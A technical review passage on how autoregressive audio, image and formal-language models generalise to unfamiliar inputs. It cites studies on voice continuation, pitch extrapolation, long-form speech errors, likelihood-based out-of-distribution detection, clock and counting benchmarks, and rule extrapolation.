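*Speaker Conditional WaveRNN* (2020) gave the vocoder a speaker embedding, a list of numbers that describes a voice. Unlike WaveNet's 109-entry code, an embedding can describe a new speaker. Adding the embedding raised listeners' ratings by about 23% for speakers and recording conditions in the training data, and up to 95% when both were new.

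### Continuing an unseen speaker

Most newer models predict tokens from a neural codec, a network that compresses sound into tokens and turns them back into sound. The codec therefore limits which sounds the model can produce. If the hypothetical piano model used a codec that could not represent a violin, no sequence of tokens would produce one. In *Do Neural Codecs Generalize?*, Wang, Shi and colleagues (2026) trained codecs on different collections of sound. On most measures, a codec trained only on English reconstructed Spanish and German better than one trained on eight languages. A speech recogniser got 4.71% of the words wrong in the reconstructed German, compared with 4.60% in the originals. But on music, animal calls and other non-speech sounds, the English codec's distortion was 7.32, compared with 5.53 for a codec that had also trained on such sounds. The codecs were trained on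 different amounts of data, so comparing the English and eight-language codecs doesn't isolate the effect of language.

*AudioLM* (Borsos, Marinier and colleagues, 2022) combines two kinds of token. Acoustic tokens come from a codec at 600 a second and preserve sound quality. Semantic tokens come from a network trained to fill in masked stretches of speech. They number at most 25 a second and carry mainly the words and intonation. AudioLM first predicts the semantic tokens, using up to 30 seconds of history, and then the acoustic tokens that go with them. A model that used only acoustic tokens kept the speaker's voice but often babbled, much like WaveNet.

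Borsos and colleagues tested AudioLM by giving it three seconds of speech from a person absent from its training data and having it generate seven more. This combines a new input with forecasting. A classifier that could recognise 291 speakers matched the continuation to the right person 92.6% of the time. When AudioLM received the semantic tokens of a recording but none of its acoustic tokens, the classifier matched the right person 3.2% of the time, so AudioLM was taking the voice from the acoustic part of the prompt.

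Listeners correctly distinguished the generated continuations from real speech in 51.2% of 1,000 judgements, which is no better than chance. However, a small network trained to do the same was right 98.6% of the time, so the generated speech differed from real speech in some regular way that people could not hear.

Borsos and colleagues also trained a version on 40,000 hours of piano music and had it continue four-second openings from performances it had not trained on. Listeners preferred its continuations to those of a version without semantic tokens in 83.3% of pairs. This shows that the semantic tokens help with melody and structure, but the test didn't compare the model with a pianist.

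*MiMo-Audio* (2025) describes a model that continues stand-up comedy, poetry readings, lectures and debates, keeping the speaker's voice and rhythm as well as background sounds such as applause. These are again forecasts from new inputs, because the model trained on a very large and varied collection of speech.

### New languages and new pairings

Voice cloning can also test a new combination. The model is given a recording of a voice in one language and must use that voice to read a text in another. *Qwen-Audio-3.0-TTS* (2026) reports an average error rate of 4.05% over 12 such pairings, ranging from 1.09% to 6.66%. An earlier model, CosyVoice3, averaged 10.09%. If each training speaker used only one language, every pairing of a voice with a second language is a new regime. But a large collection of speech probably includes some bilingual speakers, from whom the model could learn how a voice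 carries over from one language to another. The error rate counts wrong words or characters, so a low rate is only weak evidence that the accent is convincing.

*Omnilingual ASR* (2025) tests speech recognition in a more clearly new setting, using 32 languages left out of training. The model received a few recordings and transcripts from each language as part of its history. These examples greatly reduced how often it wrote in the wrong script or language, so the history supplied some of the information missing from the training data.

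### Pitch outside the trained range

In *Quasi-Periodic WaveNet*, Wu, Hayashi and colleagues (2020) ran a test that closely resembles the request for a C at 2,093 hertz. They trained networks on 4,000 one-second sine waves between 80 and 400 hertz, then requested tones from 10 to 800 hertz. Each network received the desired frequency as a number and enough of a noisy version of the wave to fill its receptive field, then had to generate one second of sound.

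Wu and colleagues requested a 20-hertz tone from an ordinary WaveNet with a window of 3,070 audio samples. The model produced a clean tone at 120 hertz, even though its input included the correct frequency and almost three cycles of the correct wave.

In the sine recurrence, x(t+1) = 2cos(ω) × x(t) − x(t−1), the coefficient 2cos(ω) at 22,050 readings a second is 1.99997 for a 20-hertz wave and 1.99883 for a 120-hertz wave. Rounding the readings to 256 levels hides a difference that small, so neighbouring readings are of little help here. The network has to compare readings that are farther apart, and the best distance depends on the frequency.

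Wu and colleagues built this dependence into the network. They multiplied each dilation by

E = readings per second / (frequency × a)

where a is the number of readings to use from each cycle. They chose a = 8, which makes E about 28 at 100 hertz and 138 at 20 hertz. Readings that are E apart are then always an eighth of a cycle apart, and the recurrence becomes

x(t) = 1.414 × x(t − E) − x(t − 2E)

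at every frequency. When sampled in this way, a 20-hertz wave gives the network the same histories as a 100-hertz wave, so weights learned from one also work for the other. The new architecture turns a frequency outside the trained range into a familiar input, much as dividing a series by its standard deviation does for a new amplitude.

The first number in each table cell is the signal-to-noise ratio in decibels, where higher means a cleaner tone. The second is the error in the logarithm of the frequency, where 0.69 is an octave.

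| Requested tone | WaveNet, 3,070 readings | WaveNet, 61 readings | Pitch-dependent network |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10–40 Hz | 24.3 / 1.75 | −18.1 / 2.93 | 21.9 / 0.00 |
| 50–80 Hz | 23.0 / 0.58 | 8.1 / 0.55 | 26.6 / 0.00 |
| 100–400 Hz | 34.5 / 0.00 | 28.8 / 0.01 | 26.0 / 0.01 |
| 450–600 Hz | 17.6 / 0.50 | 13.7 / 0.04 | 19.9 / 0.04 |
| 650–800 Hz | −0.4 / 0.48 | −14.1 / 0.12 | 2.7 / 0.06 |

The lowest group of requests was for 10, 20, 30 and 40 hertz. A model that answered all four with 120 hertz would have an error of 1.77, almost the same as the large WaveNet's. That WaveNet was the best of the three models in the trained range, so testing only there would have favoured the model that failed most clearly at 20 hertz.

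The pitch-dependent network's tones were noisy above 600 hertz, although their frequency was about right. Between 450 and 600 hertz, also outside the training range, the small WaveNet, an ordinary network, was just as accurate in pitch as the pitch-dependent one.

Speech was harder to model because a network made only of pitch-dependent layers could not capture its short-term structure, so Wu and colleagues put ordinary layers before the pitch-dependent ones. They trained this mixed network, QPNet, on about three hours of speech, then changed the pitch of test recordings while keeping the other acoustic features the same.

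| Vocoder | Pitch error, original pitch | Half the pitch | Double the pitch |
|---|---|---|---|
| WaveNet | 0.14 | 0.30 | 0.26 |
| QPNet | 0.13 | 0.23 | 0.18 |
| QPNet with many more ordinary layers | 0.15 | 0.33 | 0.26 |
| WORLD | 0.09 | 0.13 | 0.09 |

Adding ordinary layers removed the advantage, probably because their receptive field covered 3,070 readings, compared with about 384 for the pitch-dependent layers. WORLD, a conventional vocoder whose formulas treat pitch as a separate quantity, was the most accurate. But listeners found WORLD less natural than QPNet at the original pitch, and QPNet less natural than WaveNet on women's voices with the pitch raised by half.

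Some of the altered voices were new combinations of speaker and pitch, not new pitches. A man's pitch raised by half usually falls in the normal range for women, whose voices were in the training data. No recordings exist of the same people speaking the same way at the altered pitches, so the tests could not compare the altered voices with real versions.

The design assumes that a higher note has the same shape as a lower one, but faster. This is exactly true of sine waves. For the hypothetical piano, the design would help the model reach 2,093 hertz but would not make the note die away as quickly as it should.

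### Noise in the training history

Errors can also build up when a model generates a long sequence within its trained regime. Pasini, Nistal and colleagues (2024) studied this in *Continuous Autoregressive Models with Noise Augmentation Avoid Error Accumulation*, using models that predict embeddings (lists of numbers) instead of tokens. Each embedding had 64 numbers and represented about a twelfth of a second of music. Embeddings preserve small errors that rounding to tokens would remove.

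During training, Pasini and colleagues replaced each true embedding x in the history with

x̃ = k × ε + (1 − k) × x

where ε is random noise and k is a random number between 0 and 1, drawn separately for each embedding. The network did not receive k, so it had to learn which parts of its history to rely on. The target remained the next true embedding. During generation, they also added a little noise, with a weight of 0.02, to each output before feeding it back. They called the result CAM.

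The model was trained on ten-second stretches of about 20,000 single-instrument recordings, then used to generate 20-second clips. The scores below compare the statistics of generated clips with those of real ones, and lower is better. GIVT and MAR are earlier designs that also predict embeddings.

| Model | First 10 seconds | Next 10 seconds |
|---|---|---|
| GIVT | 0.865 | 0.931 |
| GIVT with noise in training | 0.514 | 0.511 |
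| MAR | 0.442 | 0.453 |
| CAM | 0.405 | 0.394 |

Without noise, both earlier designs became worse in the second ten seconds, though MAR only slightly. GIVT and CAM did not become worse when noise was used. Noise also improved the first ten seconds, when the models were already building on their own output. CAM may have improved in the second ten seconds because it then had a full ten seconds of history for every prediction.

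This result concerns forecasting. Training with noise helps the network learn to continue familiar music when the preceding audio is corrupted, and none of the tests required an unfamiliar instrument or pitch. The score could also miss a slow change from one realistic piano to another, because each ten-second piece of the clip could still resemble real recordings.

### Speech longer than the training clips

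Long outputs can combine both problems, an unfamiliar regime and a long rollout. *Speaking Longer Than Learned* (Lim, Woo and Kim, 2026) separated them in VoXtream2, a text-to-speech model trained on 50-second clips (625 steps). The model read texts from LibriSpeech-Long, a benchmark with recordings of up to four minutes that was introduced in *Long-Form Speech Generation with Spoken Language Models* (2024). The share of wrong words rose from 2.74% in the first ten seconds to 11.23% between 40 and 50 seconds, and stayed high.

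VoXtream2 numbers the steps in its history and begins to rush near step 625. Its program normally discards older steps at that point and renumbers the rest, so the loss of history could have caused the rushing. Lim and colleagues tested this by delaying the reset to step 900. The model still began to rush near step 625, where its error rate rose from 7.3% to 49.8%. The error rate hardly changed at step 900, when the reset took place.

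In training, high step numbers came only near the end of a clip, when little text remained. When the model reached a high step number with a lot of text left, a combination absent from training, it skipped words as if it were about to finish. Resetting the step number at step 375 avoided that combination and reduced the overall error from 8.63% to 4.82%.

*VoiceStar* (Peng, Li and colleagues, 2025) instead numbers each step by its progress, t/T, where t is the step and T is the total length, which the user chooses. The midpoint is 0.5 in both a 20-second clip and a 50-second one, so a longer clip adds points between 0 and 1 but none outside that range. Like the pitch-dependent dilations, these coordinates make new cases resemble those seen in training. Peng and colleagues trained the model on clips of up to 30 seconds and report clearer and more natural speech than competing models at 20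 to 50 seconds. Most of that range is longer than any training clip, but its upper end is less than twice the length of the longest one.

Better numbering does not keep the voice constant. Lim and colleagues measured how closely the generated voice matched the original speaker, on a scale where 1 is a perfect match. From the first 30-second segment to the seventh, the score fell from 0.734 to 0.595 for VoXtream2 and from 0.780 to 0.560 for Qwen3-TTS. Qwen3-TTS had trained on long speech, so unfamiliar length can't be the whole explanation. As a rollout continues, the model's own imitation of the speaker makes up more of the speech in its history.

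When Lim and colleagues hid the original recording from VoXtream2 after 30 seconds, the score fell from 0.73 to 0.23 within the next ten seconds, even though the history still contained at least 16 seconds of recent output. They then increased the model's weighting of the original recording. Together with the earlier reset, this kept the score between 0.754 and 0.770 for three and a half minutes and lowered the word error rate to 3.58%.

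In *MagpieTTS-LF*, Ghosh, Li and colleagues (2026) also extended a model without retraining it. Their program generates speech one sentence at a time, carries over information from earlier sentences, and guides the model's attention steadily forward through the text.

According to *Qwen3-TTS Technical Report* (2026), the model can produce more than ten minutes of fluent speech. Wang, Durmuş and colleagues (2026), in *Taming Long-form Text-to-Speech*, tested how reliably it does so by generating speech from each text ten times. For the smaller version of Qwen3-TTS, the average error was 2.7% on texts under 500 words and 16.6% on texts of at least 1,500 words, where the worst of the ten attempts averaged 35.2%. The larger version's average error on the longer texts was 29.9%. Most of the additional errors came from skipping ten or more words in a row or replacing a long passage with invented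 speech.

Some of the network's attention weights normally follow the text word by word. Wang, Durmuş and colleagues wrote a program that detects when these weights jump ahead or stall, goes back to that point, and regenerates the speech while restricting attention to the right part of the text. This reduced the smaller model's average error on the longest texts to 2.9%. The program did not change the model's parameters, so the model could already pronounce the words but did not reliably say them in order. For another model, VoxCPM2, the same method reduced the average error on texts of at least 1,300 words only from 18.1% to 15.9%.

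## Autoregressive models of images

The order that researchers choose for the parts of a picture determines which of them serve as history for the others.

### From pixels to tokens

PixelRNN and PixelCNN, which van den Oord and colleagues introduced in 2016, go through a picture row by row and predict each colour value as one of 256 brightness levels. The design does not encode the fact that level 51 is next to level 52, but the networks learned sensible distributions from the data, some with several peaks.

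PixelRNN uses recurrent layers, and its best version can draw on every earlier pixel. PixelCNN uses masked convolutions similar to WaveNet's. These limit which earlier pixels it can draw on but make it faster to train.

Image models are usually scored in bits per dimension, the average of −log₂ p over all the colour values in a picture, where p is the probability the model gives to the correct value. A model that gave all 256 levels the same probability would score 8 bits. On held-out CIFAR-10 photographs, PixelCNN scored 3.14 and the best PixelRNN scored 3.00. A model that always gave the correct level a probability of one eighth would also score 3.00. *Image Generation Models* (2026) reports that a later version, PixelCNN++, reached 2.92.

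OpenAI's Image GPT (2020) dropped the image-specific architecture and applied the transformer from GPT-2 to small pictures. It replaced each pixel's three values with one of 512 colours, so a picture of 32 by 32 pixels became 1,024 tokens. In *Scalable Pre-training of Large Autoregressive Image Models* (2024), El-Nouby, Klein and colleagues predicted whole patches instead of single pixels, in the same row-by-row order, with up to 7 billion parameters and 2 billion training images. Their default loss was squared error, which favours a grey patch when black and white are equally likely to come next. This is a poor way to generate pictures, but they built the network to recognise images, and it reached 84.0% accuracy on ImageNet.

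Many current generators, such as Emu3.5, predict compressed image tokens instead. Like audio models that use codecs, they can produce only what their tokens can represent.

Other models change the order. A scale-by-scale model predicts a very coarse version of the whole picture, then a finer one given the coarse one, and so on. It predicts all the tokens of a grid together, so grids of 1, 4, 16, 64 and 256 tokens would take five steps. PixelRNN already had a multi-scale version that generated a small picture and then a larger one based on it. MaskGIT starts with every token masked and repeatedly fills in those it is most confident about. *What Drives Compositional Generalization in Visual Generative Models?* (2025) calls MaskGIT autoregressive, although its order varies from picture to picture.

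### Completing the lower half of a picture

When a model generates an image row by row, completing the lower half from the upper half is forecasting, with position in place of time. PixelRNN produced varied completions of partly hidden photographs and did relatively well on textures such as water, wood and shrubbery. A program that copied earlier rows could also complete a brick wall, much as repeating past values continues a periodic signal.

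A model can complete an image correctly without learning how its parts are related. On a clock at h hours and m minutes, for example, the minute hand points 6m degrees clockwise from 12 and the hour hand 30h + m/2 degrees. At 10:10 these angles are 60 and 305 degrees, so both hands are in the upper half of the dial. Given the upper half of any held-out clock from the same set, a model trained only on clocks at 10:10 could complete the image perfectly by drawing the lower half of an empty dial.

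At 6:50, a clock's minute hand is in the upper half of the face and its hour hand is in the lower half, at 205 degrees. Given only the upper half, a model could correctly draw any time from 3:50 to 8:50 that ends in 50, but an hour hand pointing straight at the 6 would be wrong. If no training clock showed ten minutes to the hour, a correct completion would extend the relation between the hands, but if many did, the same completion would be an ordinary forecast from a new input.

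### High likelihoods for unfamiliar pictures

An autoregressive model assigns every picture a probability. A program could treat pictures with low probabilities as unfamiliar and decline to use the model's output for them, but *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?* (Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues, 2018) found that this method can fail badly. Most of the paper's numbers come from Glow, which is not autoregressive but computes likelihoods exactly by turning a picture into random noise through reversible steps. Lower scores in the table mean higher likelihoods.

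| Glow trained on | Tested on | Bits per dimension |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 photographs | Held-out CIFAR-10 | 3.464 |
| CIFAR-10 photographs | SVHN house numbers | 2.389 |
| SVHN house numbers | Held-out SVHN | 2.057 |
| FashionMNIST clothes | Held-out FashionMNIST | 2.958 |
| FashionMNIST clothes | MNIST handwritten digits | 1.833 |

A picture in either of the first two datasets has 3,072 colour values, so the difference of 1.075 bits per value is about 3,300 bits per picture. Nalisnick and colleagues found the same reversal in PixelCNN for both pairs of datasets, though they show the PixelCNN results only as histograms. A Glow trained on house numbers gave CIFAR-10 photographs lower likelihoods, so the reversal occurred in only one direction.

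Their explanation is that house numbers lie "inside" the photographs, with about the same average colour values but less variation. For example, suppose a model has correctly learned a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 in each of 100 dimensions. Points from a narrower distribution, with standard deviation 0.5, have an average log-density under the model 37.5 higher than the training data, a factor of about 10¹⁶ in density. Yet the model would almost never generate such a point, because nearly all its samples lie about twice as far from the centre.

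In line with this, moving a picture's pixels towards grey raised its likelihood, and pictures of a single colour had the highest likelihood, at 0.589 bits. Averaging five separately trained models did not remove the reversal, and neither would stopping training early. The mathematical derivation covers only a restricted version of Glow. PixelCNN should give smooth pictures high likelihoods for a more direct reason, which is that neighbouring pixels are nearly equal, so the next one is easy to predict whatever the picture shows.

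House numbers are also easier to predict for a model trained on them. A PixelCNN++ trained on SVHN scored 1.58 in *Model-agnostic out-of-distribution detection using combined statistical tests* (2022), well below the 2.92 for photographs. On house numbers, the Glow trained on photographs still scored 0.33 bits worse than the one trained on house numbers, or about 1,000 bits per picture. An evaluator who compared only the photograph model's two scores would miss this gap. That model predicted an unfamiliar kind of picture well, but it could do so by relying on the similarity of neighbouring pixels, without learning anything about digits.

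One early remedy exposed models to unfamiliar images during training. The 2022 paper combines two tests that need no such images. One checks whether an image's likelihood is unusually high or low for the training distribution, so it can flag the house-number images as too likely. The other uses the gradient of the likelihood, which can differ between two images with the same likelihood.

### GenRAVEN

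Likelihood is a poor guide to whether a model has learned a relation. Pictures that obey known rules provide a better test. Wang and colleagues compared autoregressive and diffusion models on GenRAVEN, a set of puzzles based on Raven's Progressive Matrices, a test of human reasoning. Each puzzle has three rows of three panels, and each panel has nine places that can hold an object. Three integers give the object's shape, size and colour, so the models do not have to learn to draw.

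All three rows follow the same rule, which applies a relation, such as "constant", "increase by two" or "exclusive or", to an attribute, such as size, number or position. The completed rows are needed to identify the rule, because the first two panels of a row can fit several. If the sizes are 1 and 3, for example, the next could be 5 under "increase by two" or 4 under addition. Wang and colleagues left five of the 40 rules out of training to test whether a known relation, such as "constant", would carry over to a known attribute it had not been paired with in training.

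The models trained on 4,000 puzzles per rule. The autoregressive models, GPT-2 and Mamba, generated objects one at a time, while the diffusion models started from random noise and adjusted all the places together. In the completion test, each model received the first eight panels of 50 new puzzles for each of the 40 rules. A completion was correct if one rule then held in all three rows. In the other test, the models generated puzzles from scratch, and a puzzle counted as correct if its three rows shared a rule.

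| Test | GPT2-M | Best diffusion result reported |
|---|---|---|
| Completing the last panel | 62.4% | 45.2% (DiT-S) |
| Generating a consistent puzzle from scratch | 34.6% | 70.9% (SiT-S) |

The completion scores include the five held-out rules. If GPT2-M had failed on all five, its accuracy on the 35 trained rules would have been about 71%. DiT-S's completion score depended heavily on the sampling method used to fit new panels to the given ones. A simpler method lowered it from 45.2% to 26.1%.

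Wang and colleagues explain GPT-2's weakness at generating from scratch by citing Yann LeCun's argument that small errors compound because an autoregressive model cannot go back and correct them. An independent error rate of 1.3% per object would leave about 35% of 81-place puzzles correct, which matches GPT2-M's score. But it would also leave 89% of nine-place panels correct, far more than the model achieved. Errors may instead be concentrated in the last panel of each row, where the rule restricts the answer. If the model got that panel right 70% of the time, independently in each row, 34% of its puzzles would be consistent.

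The sampling method could also contribute to the gap. GPT-2 generated whole puzzles at temperature 1. The paper's main text gives the same temperature for completions, but its appendix describes greedy decoding, which would avoid some errors caused by random sampling.

GPT2-M copied some of its output from the training set. Of the puzzles it generated from scratch, 4.1% were exact copies of training puzzles, and 14.9% of the rows were exact copies of training rows. Since every training puzzle is consistent, the copied puzzles make up about 12% of its consistent puzzles. DiT-S generated 800,000 puzzles without copying any puzzle or row. About a third of its panels appeared in the training set, but a similar share of single-attribute panels and rows matched a second set of puzzles that it had never trained on. A model that reproduces the distribution would be expected to produce such matches,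 because simple parts recur by chance.

On the held-out rules, the diffusion models completed panels at least as well as both GPT-2 and chance. This is weak evidence that they extended a relation, although Wang and colleagues conclude that diffusion models generalise better to new rules. When generating puzzles from scratch, the diffusion models produced some single rows that followed a held-out rule, but no puzzle in which all three rows did. More training data made little difference to their results on these rules.

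With more training data, GPT-2 got better at completing familiar kinds of puzzle, up to a ceiling, but the puzzles it generated from scratch became less consistent. Neither kind of model learned the rules when given 400 examples per rule. GPT-2 was also bad at generating puzzles with rules about the number or position of objects, although its training data included these rules. Its 62.4% result therefore shows partial success with new inputs, but the experiment gives no evidence that it could apply a familiar relation to a new attribute.

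### Clocks that show a requested time

Outsiders don't know exactly what current image generators were trained on, so researchers test them on conditions that are rare in photographs. Clocks are useful because advertisements nearly always show them at 10:10. In *It's Always 10:10*, Cazzaniga (2026) asked 20 current models for pictures of three clocks showing 2:35, 6:50 and 11:20. Two AI models that weren't given the requested times read the clocks, and disagreements went to a third model and then to Cazzaniga.

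| Request | All three times correct | All three at 10:10 |
|---|---|---|
| No time given | – | 69% |
| Times in digits | 34% | 21% |
| Positions of the hands in words | 30% | 18% |
| Words and a drawing of the dials | 75% | 2% |

The average combines very different results across models. When times were written in digits, both versions of OpenAI's GPT 2.5 got all nine of their pictures right, and all 18 on a second platform. Microsoft's MAI Image 2.5 got none of nine right from the written request but all nine when given the drawing, so it could draw hands at those angles but did not get the angles from the text. In an earlier trial, some models printed the requested time on the dial but left the hands at 10:10.

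Cazzaniga does not say which of the models are autoregressive. OpenAI described GPT-4o's image generator, released in 2025, as autoregressive. In its reference list, *GenOlympiad* (2026) identifies that generator as GPT-Image-1 and names GPT-Image-2.5 as a later release. The later model may work differently despite the shared name.

The bias towards 10:10 also appears in models that are not autoregressive. In *Continuous Angular Control in Text-to-Image Generation via Geometric Token Encoding*, Güzelant, Sunagad and colleagues (2026) tested four diffusion-type models and found that fewer than 1% of the generated clocks had both hands within 6 degrees of the requested position. They then trained one of these models on pictures of clocks covering the full 12 hours, with each hand's angle supplied as a sine and a cosine. This raised the share to between 63% and 78%, depending on who or what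 read the clocks.

Wider training data could therefore explain GPT 2.5's success. Güzelant and colleagues' clock model had seen clocks throughout the 12-hour cycle, so it could succeed without extending a relation to unseen times. OpenAI could have trained GPT 2.5 on similar pictures, or rewarded correct clocks during reinforcement learning. Even ordinary photographs include some clocks at other times, so 2:35 is a rare input but still within the support of the training data.

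Güzelant and colleagues tested new values in a related task, drawing a given fraction of a round object such as a pizza. For values absent from training, 84.9% of their model's pictures were within 0.10 of the requested fraction, compared with 89.5% overall. The main training set covered angles from 5 to 360 degrees in steps of 5, so the new values probably lay between ones in the training set. The sine and cosine also gave the model a useful description of angles, so it did not have to learn one from text.

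### Large numbers of objects

*Demystifying Numerosity in Diffusion Models* (2025) asked GPT-4o and the much smaller SimpleAR, which their developers describe as autoregressive, for images of one to ten objects. People then counted the objects in the images. FLUX.1-pro, a diffusion-type model, provides a comparison.

| Objects requested | GPT-4o | SimpleAR | FLUX.1-pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 42.5% | 87.5% |
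| 3 | 100% | 16.3% | 82.5% |
| 5 | 71.3% | 3.8% | 57.5% |
| 7 | 55% | 0% | 37.5% |
| 9 | 65% | 0% | 52.5% |
| 10 | 12.5% | 0% | 5% |
| Average over all ten counts | 71.1% | 9.1% | 57.1% |

GPT-4o did better than the diffusion-type model and SimpleAR did much worse, so being autoregressive does not determine how well a generator counts. The fall from 26 correct pictures out of 40 with nine objects to five out of 40 with ten is too large to put down to chance. Pictures of three objects are common, so GPT-4o's perfect scores with three objects are not evidence of a general ability to count.

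Wadhwa, Vatsa and colleagues (2026) tested requests for up to 100 objects in *NumBench*. The score is one minus the relative error, so drawing 40 objects instead of 80 would score 0.5. For requests of 76 to 100 objects, every commercial system scored 0.16 or less. GPT-4o was not among them, since the OpenAI pictures came from its predecessor DALL-E 3, a diffusion model. Scores in this range are also less reliable, because people often disagreed on how many objects a picture contained.

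Some of the error may come from objects merging. If a generator places n objects independently among M distinguishable regions, about n(n − 1)/(2M) of them will merge with others, as long as n is small compared with M. With 200 regions, the exact expected loss is 0.2 objects out of ten but 21 out of a hundred. Requests for a grid scored higher than requests for random placement, as this model predicts. However, an autoregressive generator could avoid merging objects because those it has already drawn are in its history, and merging is too rare at ten objects to explain GPT-4o's score.

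A model that fails to draw the exact number of objects requested may still respond to that number. Yue and Vance (2026), in *Same Layout, Different Count*, kept the starting noise fixed in five diffusion-type models and changed only the number in the request. Between 12 and 25 objects, Qwen-Image drew more for the larger request in 78% of the pairs whose counts differed, although only 21% of its counts from 12 to 30 were exact. FLUX.1-dev did so in 47% of such pairs, about the rate expected by chance. A similar comparison could show whether autoregressive generators draw more objects when asked for more, even beyond the counts they can draw exactly.

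Broader training data does not always fix counting errors. The 2025 study trained FLUX.1-dev on synthetic pictures with known counts, but the model still drew exactly the right number in only 3% of requests for 20 to 30 objects. Adding a layout to the starting noise raised this to as much as 96%. The noise had been determining much of the layout, and training on more examples did not change that. These results may not carry over to autoregressive generators, which do not start from such noise.

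### Unusual combinations

An image generator can produce two objects and two colours separately but fail to give each object the right colour. *DraCo* (2025) reports scores on GenEval, a standard test, for LlamaGen, an autoregressive model that predicts image tokens. LlamaGen drew a single requested object in 71% of cases and one in a requested colour in 58%, so it got the colour right in roughly 82% of the cases where it drew the object. It drew two requested objects in 34% of cases. If it coloured each one correctly at that 82% rate, independently of the other, it would satisfy about 23% of requests for two objects in different colours. It satisfied 4%. For the diffusion model SDXL, the same calculation gives 56%, and the actual score was 23%. These estimates are rough because the prompts differ between tests, but both models seem to have trouble assigning each colour to the right object.

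Combinations that contradict the training data are harder still. *Are Text-to-Image Models Inductivist Turkeys?* (2026) asked generators to draw scenes in which a scientific fact was changed. Models that were better at ordinary scenes did not always do correspondingly better on these. The paper attributes this to "prior lock-in", a strong tendency to reproduce what the training pictures showed. Janus-Pro, Show-o2 and OmniGen2 all did worse than the diffusion-type FLUX.2-dev. However, only Janus-Pro generates image tokens autoregressively, while Show-o2 and OmniGen2 combine a language model with a diffusion-type image generator. The models also differ in size and training data, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of autoregression.

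*In-Context Learning Can Help Vision-Language Models Overcome Training Priors* (2026) describes similar difficulty in getting Gemini to produce pictures such as animals with the wrong number of legs, though some of the rejected pictures were just ambiguous or badly drawn. Success would also be hard to interpret, because five-legged horses are almost absent from photographs but may be numerous in cartoons, edited pictures and earlier AI images. GenRAVEN avoids this problem because its designers chose every training example and knew which combinations were missing.

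## Longer sequences and broken rules

Formal languages are sets of strings that obey exact rules. They give researchers the same control over training data as GenRAVEN does, because a program can generate the training strings and check every output.

### Prompts that break a rule

In *Rule Extrapolation in Language Models*, Mészáros, Ujváry and colleagues (2024) trained small models on languages with two rules each, then gave them prompts that broke one of the rules. In one language, strings such as ab and aaabbb follow an order rule (every a comes before every b) and a counting rule (there are as many a's as b's).

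The prompt bbaab breaks the order rule, and no continuation can repair it. A model can still satisfy the counting rule by adding one a and ending the string, which gives bbaaba. Mészáros and colleagues call this rule extrapolation. Because bbaab lies outside the support of the training distribution, the model's predictions after it do not affect the expected loss.

Reizinger, Ujváry and colleagues had already shown this in *Position* (2024) with three transformers trained on the same language. One had ordinary training, one also learned from helpful completions of rule-breaking prompts, and one learned from harmful completions. All three reached the same test loss but followed the counting rule at very different rates. The ordinary transformer followed it on 43.7% of the rule-breaking prompts.

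Mészáros and colleagues extended the test to six languages and five architectures. The table shows how often three of the architectures followed the remaining rule. Chance is the score of a model that gives every token the same probability.

| Strings in the language | Rule the prompt breaks | Rule to keep | Chance | LSTM | Mamba | Transformer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| b, then any a's and b's | Starts with b | Even number of a's | 50% | 86% | 59% | 45% |
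| b's, then a's | b's before a's | Even number of a's | 50% | 100% | 96% | 7% |
| a's, then b's | a's before b's | Equal numbers | 15% | 38% | 30% | 66% |
| Nested and [ ] | Round brackets nest | Square brackets nest | 13% | 54% | 64% | 98% |
| a's, then b's, then c's | a's, b's, c's in order | Equal numbers | 0.3% | 7% | 10% | 19% |
| Paired and [ ], nested or not | Round brackets pair up | Square brackets pair up | 13% | 100% | 68% | 98% |

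The first two languages are regular, the simplest class in the linguist Noam Chomsky's hierarchy, yet the transformer did worst on them, and larger transformers did no better. Both languages require tracking parity, or whether the number of a's so far is even or odd. An LSTM can do this by flipping one stored bit at each a, while a transformer has to combine all the letters in a fixed number of layers.

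But even on familiar prompts, the transformer followed the parity rule only 39% of the time in one language and 16% in the other. It had not learned the rule, so it could not extend it. Its test loss was almost the same as the LSTM's, probably because parity affects only whether a string may end, and that prediction contributes little to the loss.

The transformer did best on the two context-free languages, the equal runs of a's and b's and the nested brackets. Its 66% on a's and b's is hard to interpret. The prompts were all 256 strings of eight a's and b's. Five can still become grammatical. The other 251 count as rule-breaking, although four of them, such as aaabbbbb, keep the order rule and just have too many b's. In 69 of the 251, the letters already balance, so a model that always ends the string immediately scores 27.5%. A simple linear model did this, and Mamba's 30% is barely higher.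 Another 89 have more a's than b's and need only more b's, so a model that could add b's but never an a would score up to 63%. The other 93 need more a's, as bbaab does, and the average does not show how often the transformer supplied them.

The ranking also depends on the decoding method. These scores come from greedy decoding, but with sampling the LSTM seemed to do best overall. Mészáros and colleagues report the highest value of each accuracy, which favours every model. They also gave 14 people three example strings and asked them to complete rule-breaking prompts. In the language of a's and b's, people kept the counting rule 42% of the time.

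### Whether simplicity picks out a correct completion

Mészáros and colleagues suggest that an ideal model would complete such prompts according to the simplest explanations of its training data. They adapt a theory by Ray Solomonoff, in which an explanation is a computer program that gives next-token probabilities. The prediction is a weighted average over all such programs:

p(next | prompt, D) = Σᵢ w(i | D) × pᵢ(next | prompt), where w(i | D) is proportional to 2^(−Kᵢ) × pᵢ(D)

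D is the training data and Kᵢ is the length in bits of the shortest version of program i. Each extra bit halves a program's weight. No method can find the shortest version of every program, so no computer can calculate the average exactly. The theory is therefore a standard for comparison.

In Solomonoff's original theory, enough data outweigh the initial preference for short programs. They cannot do so here. Two programs that differ only after impossible prompts give the training data the same probability, so the ratio of their weights never changes. Consider two programs for continuing a string once it contains a b:

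- Write b while a's outnumber b's, then end.
- Write whichever letter is behind until the numbers are equal, then end.

Both programs make the same predictions for every grammatical history. After bbaab, the program that writes only b's ends the string, while the one that balances the letters adds an a. Which program is shorter depends on the programming language, much as the simplicity of "green" and "grue" depends on the vocabulary. If one program were ten bits shorter, its weight would be about a thousand times the other's.

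The choice of rules is arbitrary too. The same language can also be defined as the strings whose first half is all a's and whose second half is all b's. The prompt bbaab breaks the rule about the first half, but adding three b's gives bbaabbbb, which satisfies the rule about the second half. Under these rules, bbaabbbb would count as a success and bbaaba as a failure. Mészáros and colleagues acknowledge that the rules can be defined in several equivalent ways.

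They also offer evidence that training favours simplicity. Their transformer first learned to produce strings that obeyed the order rule, which they consider simpler, and only later learned to produce strings that also had equal numbers of a's and b's. This order of learning does not determine what should follow bbaab. The theory can justify one completion only after someone has chosen a programming language. The scores therefore measure how often a model agrees with the experimenters' choice of rules.

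### Local and global cues

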